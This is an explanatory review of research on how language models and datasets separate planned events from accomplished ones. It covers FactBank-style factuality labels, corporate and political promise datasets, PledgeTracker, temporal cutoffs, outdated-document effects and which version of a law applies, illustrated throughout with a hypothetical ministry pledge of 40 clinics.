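These labels follow the scheme of FactBank, a corpus of news text that Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published in 2009. Each label combines a degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) with whether the event happened, and annotators can also mark an event as unknown. Each label also belongs to a source, either the writer or someone the writer mentions, which is why the closing has two labels. An assistant that reports all 40 clinics as open has treated the opening of the 38 as being as certain as the plan.

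The same approach works for technology news. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2021) gives an example from MEANTIME, another news corpus, in which Jobs announced an iCloud service "to sync data among all devices". On a scale from −3 (certainly did not happen) to 3 (certainly happened), the announcement scores 3 and the syncing scores 0.

### Why "will" scored lower than "might"

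In 2018 a larger corpus treated plans differently. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, labelled events in blogs, emails, reviews and other web text, which brought their corpus, UDS-IH2, to 27,289 events. They asked annotators whether, according to the author, an event had already happened or was currently happening, and how confident they were in their answer, from 0 to 4. They converted the answers to the same scale:

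score = ¾ × average confidence, if the event had happened or was happening

score = −¾ × average confidence, if it had not

An event that annotators are sure has happened therefore scores 3, and one that they are sure has not happened scores −3.

In the part of the corpus that Rudinger and colleagues analysed, events with no modal verb or negation averaged 1.00. Events under "might" averaged −1.25, and events under "will" averaged −1.88, the lowest in that comparison. Rudinger and colleagues attribute the low score for "will" to their instructions, which told annotators to mark future events as not having happened. Someone who reads "the ministry will open 40 clinics" can be sure that the clinics aren't open yet, even if they are certain to open later. Events after "plan to" averaged −2.42 and events after "promise to" −2.34, compared with 2.78 after "manage to".

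This rule is useful for catching reports that overstate progress, because a model that has learned the rule should never score a plan like a finished event. But a planned opening and one that the ministry has cancelled would both score close to −3, so the labels can't teach a model to tell them apart. The labels also wouldn't stop a model from reading "was building" as "built", because the annotators' question counts events in progress as happening. "Is building 40 clinics" could therefore score 3 before any of the clinics are finished.

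### When the wording points the wrong way

Jiang and de Marneffe trained BERT, an early language model, on seven factuality corpora. It did well on most of them, but it relied on wording that usually goes with a particular label and failed when the context required a different one. One of their examples is "Annabel could hardly believe that she had a daughter about to go to university." The word "believe" normally leaves open whether something is true, because people can believe things that are false. But readers gave the claim that Annabel had a daughter an average score of 2.38, since the sentence is about her surprise. A model relying on the usual meaning of "believe" would label the claim unknown.

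Ordinary readers also disagree with trained annotators about reported speech. FactBank's annotators had linguistic training and instructions to ignore both their knowledge of the world and the surrounding text. They labelled events reported with "say" as unknown, because people can say false things. When other researchers gave parts of the corpus to ordinary readers with minimal guidelines, the readers often marked these events as facts.

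FactBank's stricter labels suit a research assistant better than readers' labels. Miller found that health organisations described programmes as national when they were still pilots, and many readers will believe a press release that does this. An assistant trained on readers' labels could learn to drop "the ministry said" and present the claim as established. Training on FactBank's labels would encourage it to keep the attribution until it found other evidence.

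### A bigger corpus and a test of its labels

*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels 112,276 events, more than ten times as many as FactBank. Each event has one of five labels: certainly happened, certainly did not happen, possible, possibly not, or unknown. In the paper's example, "After the play, Alice might celebrate", the play is a fact and the celebration is "possible".

About 94% of the events in the corpus are labeled as having certainly happened, and only 3.5% as "possible". A model could therefore label every event a fact and be right about 94% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Li and colleagues calculated F1 for each of the five labels and averaged the scores. The best model trained on the corpus scored 47.6% and found only 37.5% of the possible events. GPT-4, given five examples and reasoning step by step, scored 42.8% on a smaller sample. It found 58.6% of the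 possible events, but fewer than half of the events it labeled possible were labeled possible in the corpus.

The corpora also differ in how often they use the label "unknown". Li and colleagues found that it makes up about a third of FactBank's labels, compared with 0.3% of MAVEN-Fact's. Differences in the texts, or in how each corpus treats reported speech, may explain part of the gap. Either way, a developer who merged the two without adjustment would teach a model to be inconsistent about when to say that it can't tell.

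Li and colleagues then tested whether factuality labels could reduce hallucination. They prepared 450 yes-or-no questions likely to mislead a model, each about an event that its document did not present as a fact. They then added labels to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Labels in the prompt | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Predicted by a smaller trained model | 86.2 | 94.4 |
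| Correct labels from the corpus | 88.9 | 97.8 |

GPT-4's error rate fell by two thirds when given predicted labels. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3 had trained on the labels, so the experiment supports giving an assistant labels while it works, such as by marking a note about clinics "planned". It does not show that training on the corpus would help.

The questions are also a poor match for status errors. One document about a bus bombing reports claims that the bus company had been threatened for refusing to pay protection money, and adds that the militants denied any involvement. The question was whether the bombing happened because the company had refused to pay, and the answer marked correct was "No". The document leaves the motive open, so the best answer would be that nobody knows. With only two options, a label that casts doubt on an event strongly hints at "No". An assistant that learned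 to treat doubt as "No" would turn "the ministry may have opened the clinics" into "the ministry has not opened them".

It's also surprising that the predicted labels helped so much, because the model that supplied them had missed about two thirds of the possible events in the main test. Some of the improvement may have come from prompting GPT-4 to assess whether events had happened, even when the label was wrong. A control with random labels would have helped separate the effect of the prompting from the effect of the labels' accuracy.

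### Newer models and reported claims

*Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models on FactBank without giving them solved examples. The models had to find the events, identify who was making each claim and choose a label. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", for example, the phasing out is labeled true according to the company but unknown according to the writer.

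DeepSeek R1, helped by a separate model trained to find events, achieved the best result, an F1 of 72.0%. The previous best was 69.5%, from a model trained on FactBank. But on claims attributed to people or organisations mentioned in the text, R1 scored only 25.3%, and the other models did worse.

Murzaku and Rambow sorted 326 of R1's errors on these claims. In 123 R1 gave the wrong source, in 150 it missed an event or marked one that the annotators had not, and in 53 it chose the wrong label. Those 53 include the errors that matter most here, in which R1 labelled future events as true or probable instead of unknown. Their example is "Mary offered to buy an apple", which leaves open whether she bought it. Such errors make up at most about a sixth of the 326, so R1's 25.3% doesn't mean that it misread three quarters of the plans. Confusion about sources could still damage a research report,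 for example if an assistant attributed a minister's claim to the newspaper that quoted it.

R1 and the other six models all date from early 2025 or before, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Promise datasets that don't record whether anyone kept the promise

ML-Promise is a dataset for "corporate promise verification", and SemEval-2025 Task 6, also known as PromiseEval, is a related benchmark. In *ESGPT*, Lee and Kim (2026) used PromiseEval to train a model on company reports about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. They report that annotators marked whether a passage contains a promise, whether it offers supporting evidence, how clear that evidence is and when someone could verify the promise. Despite the benchmark's name, none of these labels records whether the company kept the promise.

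*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) also lists ML-Promise as a dataset that does not use later evidence. But *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) describes both resources as training data for sorting promises into fulfilled, partially fulfilled and broken. An assistant that relied on the second paper's literature review would report that researchers had checked outcomes when they had only labelled the promises.

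The timing label, which records when a promise can be verified, could cause a similar mistake. Its options are "Already", "Less than 2 years", "2 to 5 years", "More than 5 years" and "N/A". "Already" could be misread as meaning that the company has kept its promise.

The line between a promise and a fact is also unclear. One passage in Lee and Kim's benchmark states that a company's safety staff "receive extensive safety training", and the answer marked correct is that it contains a target, commitment or promise. GPT-5.1 and three other commercial models answered that it does not, which is reasonable because the passage describes what the company does now. Training a model on this label may help it recognise how companies express commitments, but could also teach it to treat current practice as a plan.

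### Comparing ministers' promises with the law

Antonakaki and Ioannidis took three promises from ministers' speeches about each of three Greek laws, on labour protection, public contracts and civil protection. They asked Llama 3.3 whether the law contained what the minister had promised. A promise is "fulfilled" if the law delivers it directly, "deferred" if delivery depends on a later ministerial decision or decree, and "contradicted" if exceptions in the law cancel it.

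The model classified two of the nine promises as fulfilled, five as deferred and two as contradicted. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that Greek laws systematically leave commitments to later decisions, but they chose the promises by hand, and nine are far too few to support this. They report no accuracy figure, and no legal expert had reviewed the verdicts, although they planned such a review.

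"Deferred" is still a useful category for a research assistant, because it describes a stage that "passed" and "not passed" would hide. For example, one article of the labour law left its conditions and procedure to a joint ministerial decision, due within six months of the law's enactment in 2021. Antonakaki and Ioannidis write that the decision had not yet appeared when they analysed the law. An assistant with only the information that parliament had passed the law could tell a worker to use a procedure that didn't exist.

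"Fulfilled" is easier to misunderstand. It means that a provision is in the enacted text, not that anyone has carried it out, so it corresponds to "adopted" rather than "in force" or "achieved its aim". "Deferred" goes out of date as soon as the minister issues the missing decision, and someone who read only the original law would not notice.

The parliamentary transcripts that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected are from 2025, but the laws are from 2016, 2020 and 2021. If the promises came from those transcripts, some may be about later amendments, which the original text of the laws could not contain.

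### Following a pledge over time

Chen, Deng and colleagues developed *PledgeTracker* (2025) with fact-checkers at Full Fact. For a pledge such as "We will ban trail hunting", the system produces a timeline of events, each with a date and a link, rather than a single verdict. It searches the web, generates more specific questions from what it finds and searches again. GPT-4o then extracts events from the pages and converts phrases such as "two days ago" into dates. Finally, it removes events that don't help to show progress, such as critics calling trail hunting a "smokescreen" for illegal fox hunting.

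This last step is the most important for separating progress from talk. Fact-checkers reviewed 1,559 events that an early version had found for 50 Labour Party pledges, and judged only 27% useful for assessing whether the government was keeping its promise. An assistant that treated every related event as progress would greatly overstate what the government had done.

From June to September 2025, two fact-checkers who also co-wrote the paper used the full system in their normal work. About 76% of the events it kept were useful, and it kept 55% of the useful events it had extracted. The 55% doesn't account for events the search never found, so the system's real coverage was probably lower.

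Chen and colleagues compared PledgeTracker with Google Search and with GPT-4o using web search, on 13 requests. The F1 score for finding useful pages was 0.78 for PledgeTracker, 0.23 for Google and 0.03 for GPT-4o. Only one of GPT-4o's 61 pages fell within the requested week, which is a serious failure for a tool that people might use to find out what has changed recently. But the comparison favoured PledgeTracker, because it included only requests for which PledgeTracker had already found at least one useful event.

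In one case, PledgeTracker alerted Full Fact's fact-checkers that private-school families had lost a court challenge to the government's tax on school fees. Full Fact's page still listed the challenge as under way, so the fact-checkers updated it.

Anyone using a timeline still has to read the verbs. Another useful entry reported that two public energy bodies "will together invest" more than £8.3 billion. The entry has a date and a reliable source, but the date is that of the government's announcement, and the investment was still to come. An assistant that summarised the timeline as a list of achievements would wrongly report the money as already spent.

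### Judging promises by later evidence

The dataset by Kannan and colleagues comes closest to labelling the whole path from promise to outcome. It uses documents that 50 companies filed for their initial public offerings (IPOs), when they first sold shares to the public. Annotators compared 1,000 of the companies' claims about the future with later filings and chose one of five outcomes for each. To prevent two common mistakes, the rules don't let annotators treat missing evidence as failure or label a claim "not delivered" before its deadline.

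Kannan and colleagues then asked eight models to judge the same claims. The table shows the percentage of all claims that people and four of the models assigned to each outcome. The models' rows don't add up to 100, largely because some outputs were missing or invalid.

| Judge | Delivered | Partially delivered | Not delivered | Reversed | Can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 36.9 | 29.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 29.7 |
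| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5 | 16.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.8 | 24.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 46.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Gemma and the larger Llama labeled far more promises as delivered than people did, and far fewer as partially delivered. This looks like overstating progress, as if an assistant had reported that all 40 clinics were open when only 12 were. GPT-6 Luna was much more cautious, so a correction that made Gemma more careful could make GPT-6 Luna worse.

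The models' accuracy ranged from 18.1% to 44.1%. A program that answered "delivered" every time would have scored 36.9%, only 7.2 percentage points below the best model. Some of the disagreement between the models and the annotators may come from the evidence. The annotators cited later filings, while the models received up to eight passages selected from filings and web pages, and the search may have missed the page showing that a company had delivered.

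The human labels have limits too. Companies write their own filings and have good reason to describe a promise as kept. Kannan and colleagues also chose companies whose filings included a letter from a founder or chief executive, and these letters tend to contain a lot of aspirational language. So the 36.9% does not show how often companies in general keep their promises.

These resources treat the same promise differently. Suppose the invented ministry has opened 12 of its 40 promised clinics, under a law that lets the minister choose the sites.

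| Resource | What it asks | Likely answer for the clinics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ML-Promise and SemEval-2025 Task 6 | Does the text contain a promise, and when can someone verify it? | Yes, in less than two years |
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis | Does the law contain what the minister promised? | Deferred |
| Chen and colleagues | Which dated events show progress? | A timeline of clinic openings |
| Kannan and colleagues | Does later evidence show that the promise came true? | Partially delivered |

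All four answers could be right at once. Only the last two would tell a patient whether any clinic is open.

### Whether training on the labels would improve reports

Training can also push a model away from careful wording. In preference training, developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare pairs. A rater who can't see the source may prefer "The ministry has opened 40 clinics" to "The ministry planned to open 40 clinics, but I could not confirm that any are open." Belem and colleagues raised this as a possible cause of hardened wording but did not test it.

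Raters who dislike hedging would not necessarily prefer answers that report plans as accomplished facts. "The ministry will open 40 clinics in 2027" is just as decisive as "The ministry has opened 40 clinics", and only the second is wrong if the clinics are still planned. To test whether preference training encourages this error, researchers could give raters pairs of answers that sound equally certain but differ on whether the event has happened, and show the source to only half the raters. They could then check whether the model makes the error more often after preference training than before. If the problem is that raters can't see the source, showing it to them may work better than rewarding cautious language.

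Lee and Kim provide some evidence on how labelled data affects written reports. They trained Qwen3 8B on 30,000 examples from 35 ESG tasks and a set of general instructions, and its accuracy on questions about corporate commitments rose from 65.7% to 73.4%. They also compared climate reports on the oil company Petrobras by their model, ESGPT, and by SusGen-GPT, another model for sustainability reports. SusGen-GPT wrote that Petrobras disclosed three categories of emissions, then added that there was no explicit data for the third. ESGPT correctly listed only the first two as disclosed.

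This is encouraging, but it concerns one company, and the error was about what Petrobras had disclosed rather than whether a plan had been carried out. Only about a tenth of the training examples came from PromiseEval, and Lee and Kim did not train a version without them. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the promise labels may not have contributed to the better report.

None of the studies described here trained a research agent on factuality or promise labels and then counted the plans it reported as accomplished facts. Such an experiment would need to train one copy of an agent on the labels and another on an equal amount of other text, then have both write reports about the same unfinished projects. Examples about promises would also need dates, since a promise can go from "partially delivered" to "delivered" within a month. Real outcomes can take years to collect,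 which is one reason to use artificial examples like InFi-Check's rewritten predictions.

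## Dates in training, outdated documents and laws not yet in force

A model can understand "will open by 2027" and still misreport the clinics, because the right verb also depends on today's date and on what has happened since the announcement. Training gives a model little information about either. A web search can supply this information, but it also returns old documents, and models often base their answers on an outdated one even when they would have answered correctly without it.

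### Where a model's "present" comes from

Language models are trained on web pages from many years, and much of that text is undated. The date a crawler collected a page is a poor substitute. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali et al., 2026) uses web crawls from 2024 and 2025 in which only 30–40% of the addresses were new. Earlier crawls had already visited the rest, and the content at those addresses may or may not have changed. A 2025 crawl can therefore contain both a ministry's 2020 announcement of a plan and the news that the ministry has dropped it.

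A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. If a plan was announced shortly before the cutoff, the data may include the announcement but not the outcome. Training data ending in December 2023 could include England's plan for 40 new hospitals, but not the government's January 2025 decision to reset the timetable.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* locates the present that a model's verb tenses imply. The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was" or "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"):

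implied current year = first year y for which p(past) < p(present or future)

Across 13 models without instruction training, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. For OLMo2, a model family with public training data, the researchers also counted which tenses appeared with which years in that data. The counts implied 2023 or 2024, depending on the method, as did the models. The tense a model uses for a year seems to depend largely on the tenses used with that year in its training data.

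Telling the model the date doesn't fix this. The researchers trained a small version of OLMo2 to expect the current year in its system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's question. The model named the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 2041, the model answered "2041" but still switched from past to future tense at 2024. The best of the other models tested this way, Qwen3.5-27B, matched 53.3% of the targets.

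This habit could cause errors in both directions when an agent has to supply a missing verb. In December 2026, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 may write "will open" for clinics due in 2025, even if they have already opened. It may also write "opened" for clinics due in 2023, even if the ministry missed that date. But the experiment measured only the word that follows a very short prompt, so the habit may matter much less when the model has a source page with a clear verb.

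Later knowledge can also cause errors in answers about earlier plans. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking what year the Tokyo Olympics were, as of 2019, scheduled to take place. The answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021, when the postponed games took place. An assistant writing the history of a building programme could make the same mistake by presenting a revised opening date as the original one, which would hide the delay.

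### Training on dated text

One possible remedy is to put dates into the training text. Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested this on small models in *Specialists Learn Faster*. They used invented people so that they would know every fact the models had seen.

The dataset for the smallest model described 25,000 generated people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Each person appeared 1,000 times in records from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays never changed, but employers changed fairly often. A typical record began "In 2010," and then described where the person was born, studied and worked.

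The researchers arranged the same records into six training sets, three in chronological order and three shuffled. For each order, one set had the year on every record, one on half of them and one on none. They trained models with 110 to 682 million parameters on these sets and asked the models questions about particular years, such as where someone worked in 2005.

The smallest model answered well for every period when trained on shuffled records with years, but when trained on chronological records with years, it did well only on the period it had just been trained on. By the time it reached 2020, it had largely forgotten the 2005 records, and this happened in each of the five passes through the data. Adding the year to every record was therefore not enough, because whether the model learned to use the year depended on the order of the records.

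Zhao and Zhu explain this by comparing the best possible predictor that ignores the year with the best one that uses it:

benefit of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = MI(V; Y | I)

Here V is the value (such as the employer), Y is the year and I identifies the fact (such as John's employer). MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the value when you already know which fact it is.

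Suppose half of the records about a hypothetical clinic describe it as planned, half describe it as open, and the year always determines which. In a shuffled set, knowing the year provides one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. In a chronological set, the model reads a long run of "planned" records and then a long run of "open" ones. Within each run the year adds no information, so training does little to teach the model what the year means. Zhao and Zhu found that the benefit was close to zero in their chronological data.

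Models trained chronologically did, however, need 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new or corrected fact. In the smallest models trained without years, for example, replacing an old fact took 51 steps after chronological training and 88 after shuffled training. A developer might therefore have to choose between good recall of history and fast updates, although Zhao and Zhu propose a way of organising the data that is meant to provide both.

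None of this tests whether a model can tell a plan from a fact, because the records contain only what was true in each year and include no plans, such as that John "will join" a company. A model could answer every question correctly and still treat an announcement as an accomplished fact. Adding dated plans to the records, some later carried out and others cancelled, would make the experiment much more relevant.

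Other projects use dates to keep later knowledge out. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate models with different yearly cutoffs. *TiMoE* (2025) combines models trained on different slices of time and switches off any whose text is newer than the year in the question. This reduced date-inconsistent answers by about 15% on 10,000 questions, with a slight loss on standard tests. The approach would suit someone who wants to know what was planned in 2019, but an assistant asked about the clinics today needs the latest evidence. *TiMoE* also sorts text by collection date, so an old announcement in a new crawl would go into the wrong slice.

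Developers can also move the cutoff forward by training an existing model on newer text. Öncel and colleagues did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then asked them questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six scored higher on events after the original cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on older events usually improved too, probably because the new web crawls contained so many old pages.

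These averages don't show how many individual answers changed. After the update, the larger OLMo2 model corrected 25.3% of its true-or-false answers about recent events, but got 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. The updated model still has a cutoff, so it needs to search to find out whether a clinic opened last month.

### What one outdated document can do

Searching introduces a different risk, which is that a model may find an outdated document and abandon a correct answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested for this in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, using 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed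 that advice.

The researchers first asked each question without any document. They then added a short statement of the old advice and asked again. The poisoning rate counts only questions that the model had answered correctly the first time:

poisoning rate = correct answers lost after adding the old document ÷ correct answers without a document

When a neutral label gave only the document's year, the rate was 30% for Llama and 37% for Qwen. These figures are rough because they come from small versions of the two models and about 50 medical questions each. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

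With this instruction, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% across all four subjects and four models. Those prompts also described the old advice as the "most current" documentation, so a model that adopted it was doing what it had been told. The neutral results are better evidence of a weakness in the models. However, a developer who tells a research assistant to rely on its sources rather than its memory may unintentionally give it a similar instruction.

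Larger or newer models were not reliably safer. Llama 70B had the highest rate in medicine and the lowest in software. In a separate test, one old document overturned GPT-5.5's answers to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly. When six open models received up-to-date medical advice instead, none of their correct answers became wrong, and they corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong answers.

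### Stating when the old advice stopped applying

Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 cases with a clear changeover date and kept the old document exactly the same. They changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was still valid in one version and out of date in the other. The model had to choose between the old answer and the new one. They measured:

applicability gap = share of old answers while the advice is valid − share of old answers after it has expired

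A model that switches correctly on every item scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. The researchers also tried stating explicitly when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
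| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Changing the date of the question had little effect by itself. When the end date was stated, Qwen 72B switched correctly on all 50 items in both formats, and Llama 70B did so on 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved much less.

The prompt for the first column gave the dates of the document and the question but not the date the advice changed, which a model could know only from memory. The low scores in that column therefore don't show that the models can't compare dates. Adding that end date replaced a hard recall problem with an easy comparison. This is encouraging for anyone building a research assistant, because a record can store an end date.

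Ranking search results by both relevance and recency helped less, reducing poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and incorrect dates could push the outdated document to the top.

### Why a target date is different from an end date

The study did not test announcements. Every old document in it contained advice that had once been right, whereas the announcement of 40 clinics was never evidence that any had opened. Still, the results suggest that adding "March 2025" to the announcement would do little to stop an assistant from relying on it after the plan changed. Adding "replaced in January 2026 by a plan for 25 clinics" would probably help much more.

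Most announcements give a target date rather than an end date, though, and a model could easily confuse the two. A treatment guideline that expires on 1 June no longer applies on 2 June, but an announcement that a clinic is due to open on 1 June doesn't show whether it is open on 2 June. The skill at comparing dates that gave Qwen 72B a perfect score could therefore lead a model to write "has opened" just because the target date has passed.

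An assistant's notes should record a planned date separately from any evidence that the event happened. For example, a note about a clinic could read "due to open June 2026; no report of opening found by 5 December 2026". A careful model can then write that the clinic was due to open in June but that it found no confirmation of the opening.

### Knowing which law was in force

Laws provide a cleaner test than clinics because they usually have an official start date. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on Chinese law. In the tasks about statutes, the models answered mostly from memory. One task was to give the date a version of a law took effect, another was to identify the version in force on a given date, and a third was to say whether a given version was in force on a given date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models when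 they answered directly and when they reasoned first.

| Model | Start date: direct / reasoning | Version in force: direct / reasoning | Was it in force? direct / reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 / 80.6 | 60.0 / 58.6 | 66.9 / 90.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 / 85.8 | 59.5 / 60.6 | 64.2 / 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 / 85.4 | 45.6 / 57.7 | 60.8 / 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.0 / 59.0 | 40.0 / 37.4 | 49.2 / 78.9 |
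| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 / 5.6 | 12.8 / 4.2 | 53.5 / 45.2 |

Reasoning raised the first four models' scores on the third task by 24 to 30 points, probably because these models often know the start date but don't compare it with the date in the question unless they work through the problem. Reasoning helped much less with naming the right version, where no model exceeded 61%. Models often named the right law but got its version label wrong, and GPT-5.4's label errors were mostly omissions. A report can make the same mistake by citing "the Labour Code" without specifying which version.

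The third task comes close to testing whether models can tell if a law has taken effect. But Li and colleagues report one accuracy figure that covers two opposite errors, treating a future law as already in force and overlooking a repeal, so their results don't show how often models make the first error. A research agent could also look up the dates that these models had to remember, and would then mainly need to compare them.

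A law can be in force today without governing the case at hand. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events took place, with some exceptions. A Chinese court deciding a dispute in 2023 over a guarantee given in 2016 might have to use the law that preceded the 2021 Civil Code. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, built a test from 51,956 civil judgments, half decided under the old laws and half under the Code. They gave nine models samples of these cases and compared the provisions each model chose with those the court had cited:

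score = provisions with the correct version ÷ provisions chosen by the model or the court

For example, suppose a court applied the old versions of three provisions. If a model chose the same three but gave one in its new version and added an irrelevant fourth, the score would be 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new Civil Code and below 0.25 on cases under earlier laws. Applying the Code where an earlier law governed accounted for 69% to 94% of each model's errors, after weighting for the number of laws in a case. The models made these errors even though, on separate questions, they were 88% to 100% accurate at recognising whether a provision came from the Code or an earlier law, and over 80% accurate on the rules about when each applies.

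A reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law was retroactive raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42 at its high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from about 0.02 to 0.11. Huang and colleagues compared the reminders only on old-law cases, so it isn't clear whether a reminder would also make models choose the old law when the new one governs. The prompts that stopped small models from assuming completion did cause this kind of overcorrection.

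These errors resemble overstated status because they amount to applying the Civil Code to a time before it took effect. But the Code was already in force when the courts decided all of these cases, so the study doesn't show how often a model would apply a bill that parliament is still debating.

### Published answers that cited future laws

*Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (Bui and Tran Minh, 2026) has a count that looks more directly relevant. Bui and Tran Minh matched citations in questions and answers published on thuvienphapluat.vn, a large Vietnamese legal portal, to versions of the law. Of the 78,361 answers whose citations they could match, 4,817 (about 6%) cited a law that was not yet in force on the day the answer was published.

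This is not an error rate for AI. Bui and Tran Minh don't identify the "writers" of the answers or attribute the answers to AI. Some of the answers date from 2016 and 2017, years before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed.

The count may also be a poor measure of how often people make errors, because it includes answers that correctly cite a future law, such as by explaining that it will apply from July. It also relies on the portal's data about when laws were in force, which Bui and Tran Minh did not check against the official gazette. They found the dates for the Criminal Code unreliable. Their program first matched 442 citations in answers from 2016 and 2017 to the 2015 Code, which took effect only in 2018, then compared the wording and moved them to the 1999 Code.

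The collection is more useful as an example of what a research agent may find. Over a third of the answers, 28,540, now cite at least one law that is no longer in force, though most of these cited a law that was valid at the time. One answer, published on 1 January 2025, correctly quoted the law on leave for new fathers, but that law was replaced six months later. An assistant that quoted this answer today would give the wrong rule. An assistant that retrieved an answer about a future law could also present that law as already in force by leaving out the words "from July".

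### A record with two kinds of date

A publication date shows when someone made a statement, but not when its content applies. A database can store both the period when a fact or rule applies (valid time) and the time when the database recorded it (transaction time). The following invented records concern the price of a clinic visit.

| Recorded | What the source says | Stage | Applies from | Applies until |
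| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January 2024 | A visit costs €10 | In force | 1 January 2024 | No end date yet |
| 14 October 2026 | A visit would cost €15 | Proposed | 1 January 2027, if adopted | No end date yet |

Suppose a patient asks on 5 December 2026 what a visit costs. The correct answer is €10, which an assistant can find by checking the "applies from" column. If it relies on the newest document instead, it will answer €15, a fee that has only been proposed.

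If parliament has not voted on the proposal by 1 January 2027, the price will still be €10, but a program that looks only at dates will switch to €15. The program also needs the proposal's legislative stage, and it should close the first record only when it has evidence that the new price became law. Parliament might also change the proposed start date before that date arrives, as the EU did with the AI Act.

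*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a memory for AI agents that keeps such records. When a new statement gives a different value for a recorded property, the program adds an end date to the old value and links it to the new one. In four tests on changing software facts, an agent with ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, compared with 0% to 3% for Yadav's system. Each test had only 20 to 30 pairs of simple statements, and Yadav sells the product.

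The new statement in each pair also described a real change. If a program extracted "a visit, costs, €15" from the proposal and lost the word "would", the same rule would retire the correct price. Checking how similar the texts are offers little protection against this error. Yadav measured slightly higher similarity to the original for statements that contradicted it (0.81) than for paraphrases (0.80). A search engine of this kind would probably also rate "will open 40 clinics" and "has opened 40 clinics" as very similar.

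Even when a change has really happened, the last statement an agent receives about it may be out of date. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested an agent's memory program on 130 changes from software projects. After receiving each old value followed by the new one, the program answered 98.5% of questions correctly. It then received the old statements again, as if the agent had reopened an old file, and accuracy fell to 10.8% because the program treated each old value as a new change.

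A rule against restoring retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but it fails when a change has actually been reversed. Suppose an assistant reads that the clinics will open in 2027, then that the date has moved to 2029, and then that it is 2027 again. The last page may be a repost of the original press release, or the ministry may have restored the original date. No program can get both cases right from only the values and the order in which it read them. It also needs information about where the last statement came from and whether that source had the authority to change the plan.

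A stricter search filter doesn't solve this. *TimelyRAG* (2026) found that weighing a document's dates together with its relevance gave better search results than removing every document whose effective period didn't fit the question. A strict filter could also discard the proposal that explains why the price may rise in January, which a report on clinic fees ought to mention.

Showing a model the whole history can also lower its accuracy. When Yadav gave a small model a note that a value "was A; is now B" instead of only the current value, its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 84.6%. An assistant asked only for today's price might do better with just the rule in force. To report how the price has changed, it would need both records, with the second still marked "proposed".

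## Testing whether an assistant separates intent from outcome

No audit or experiment has yet measured how often research assistants report plans as accomplished facts. To measure this, researchers would need a set of plans and finished projects whose status has been checked, and a way to count both plans reported as finished and finished projects reported as plans. Existing benchmarks include useful parts of such a test, and one contains this error by design.

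### Planting the error on purpose

*InFi-Check* tests whether models can find errors in a summary when given the original article. One of its nine methods for creating errors restates a prediction as a fact, for example by changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew".

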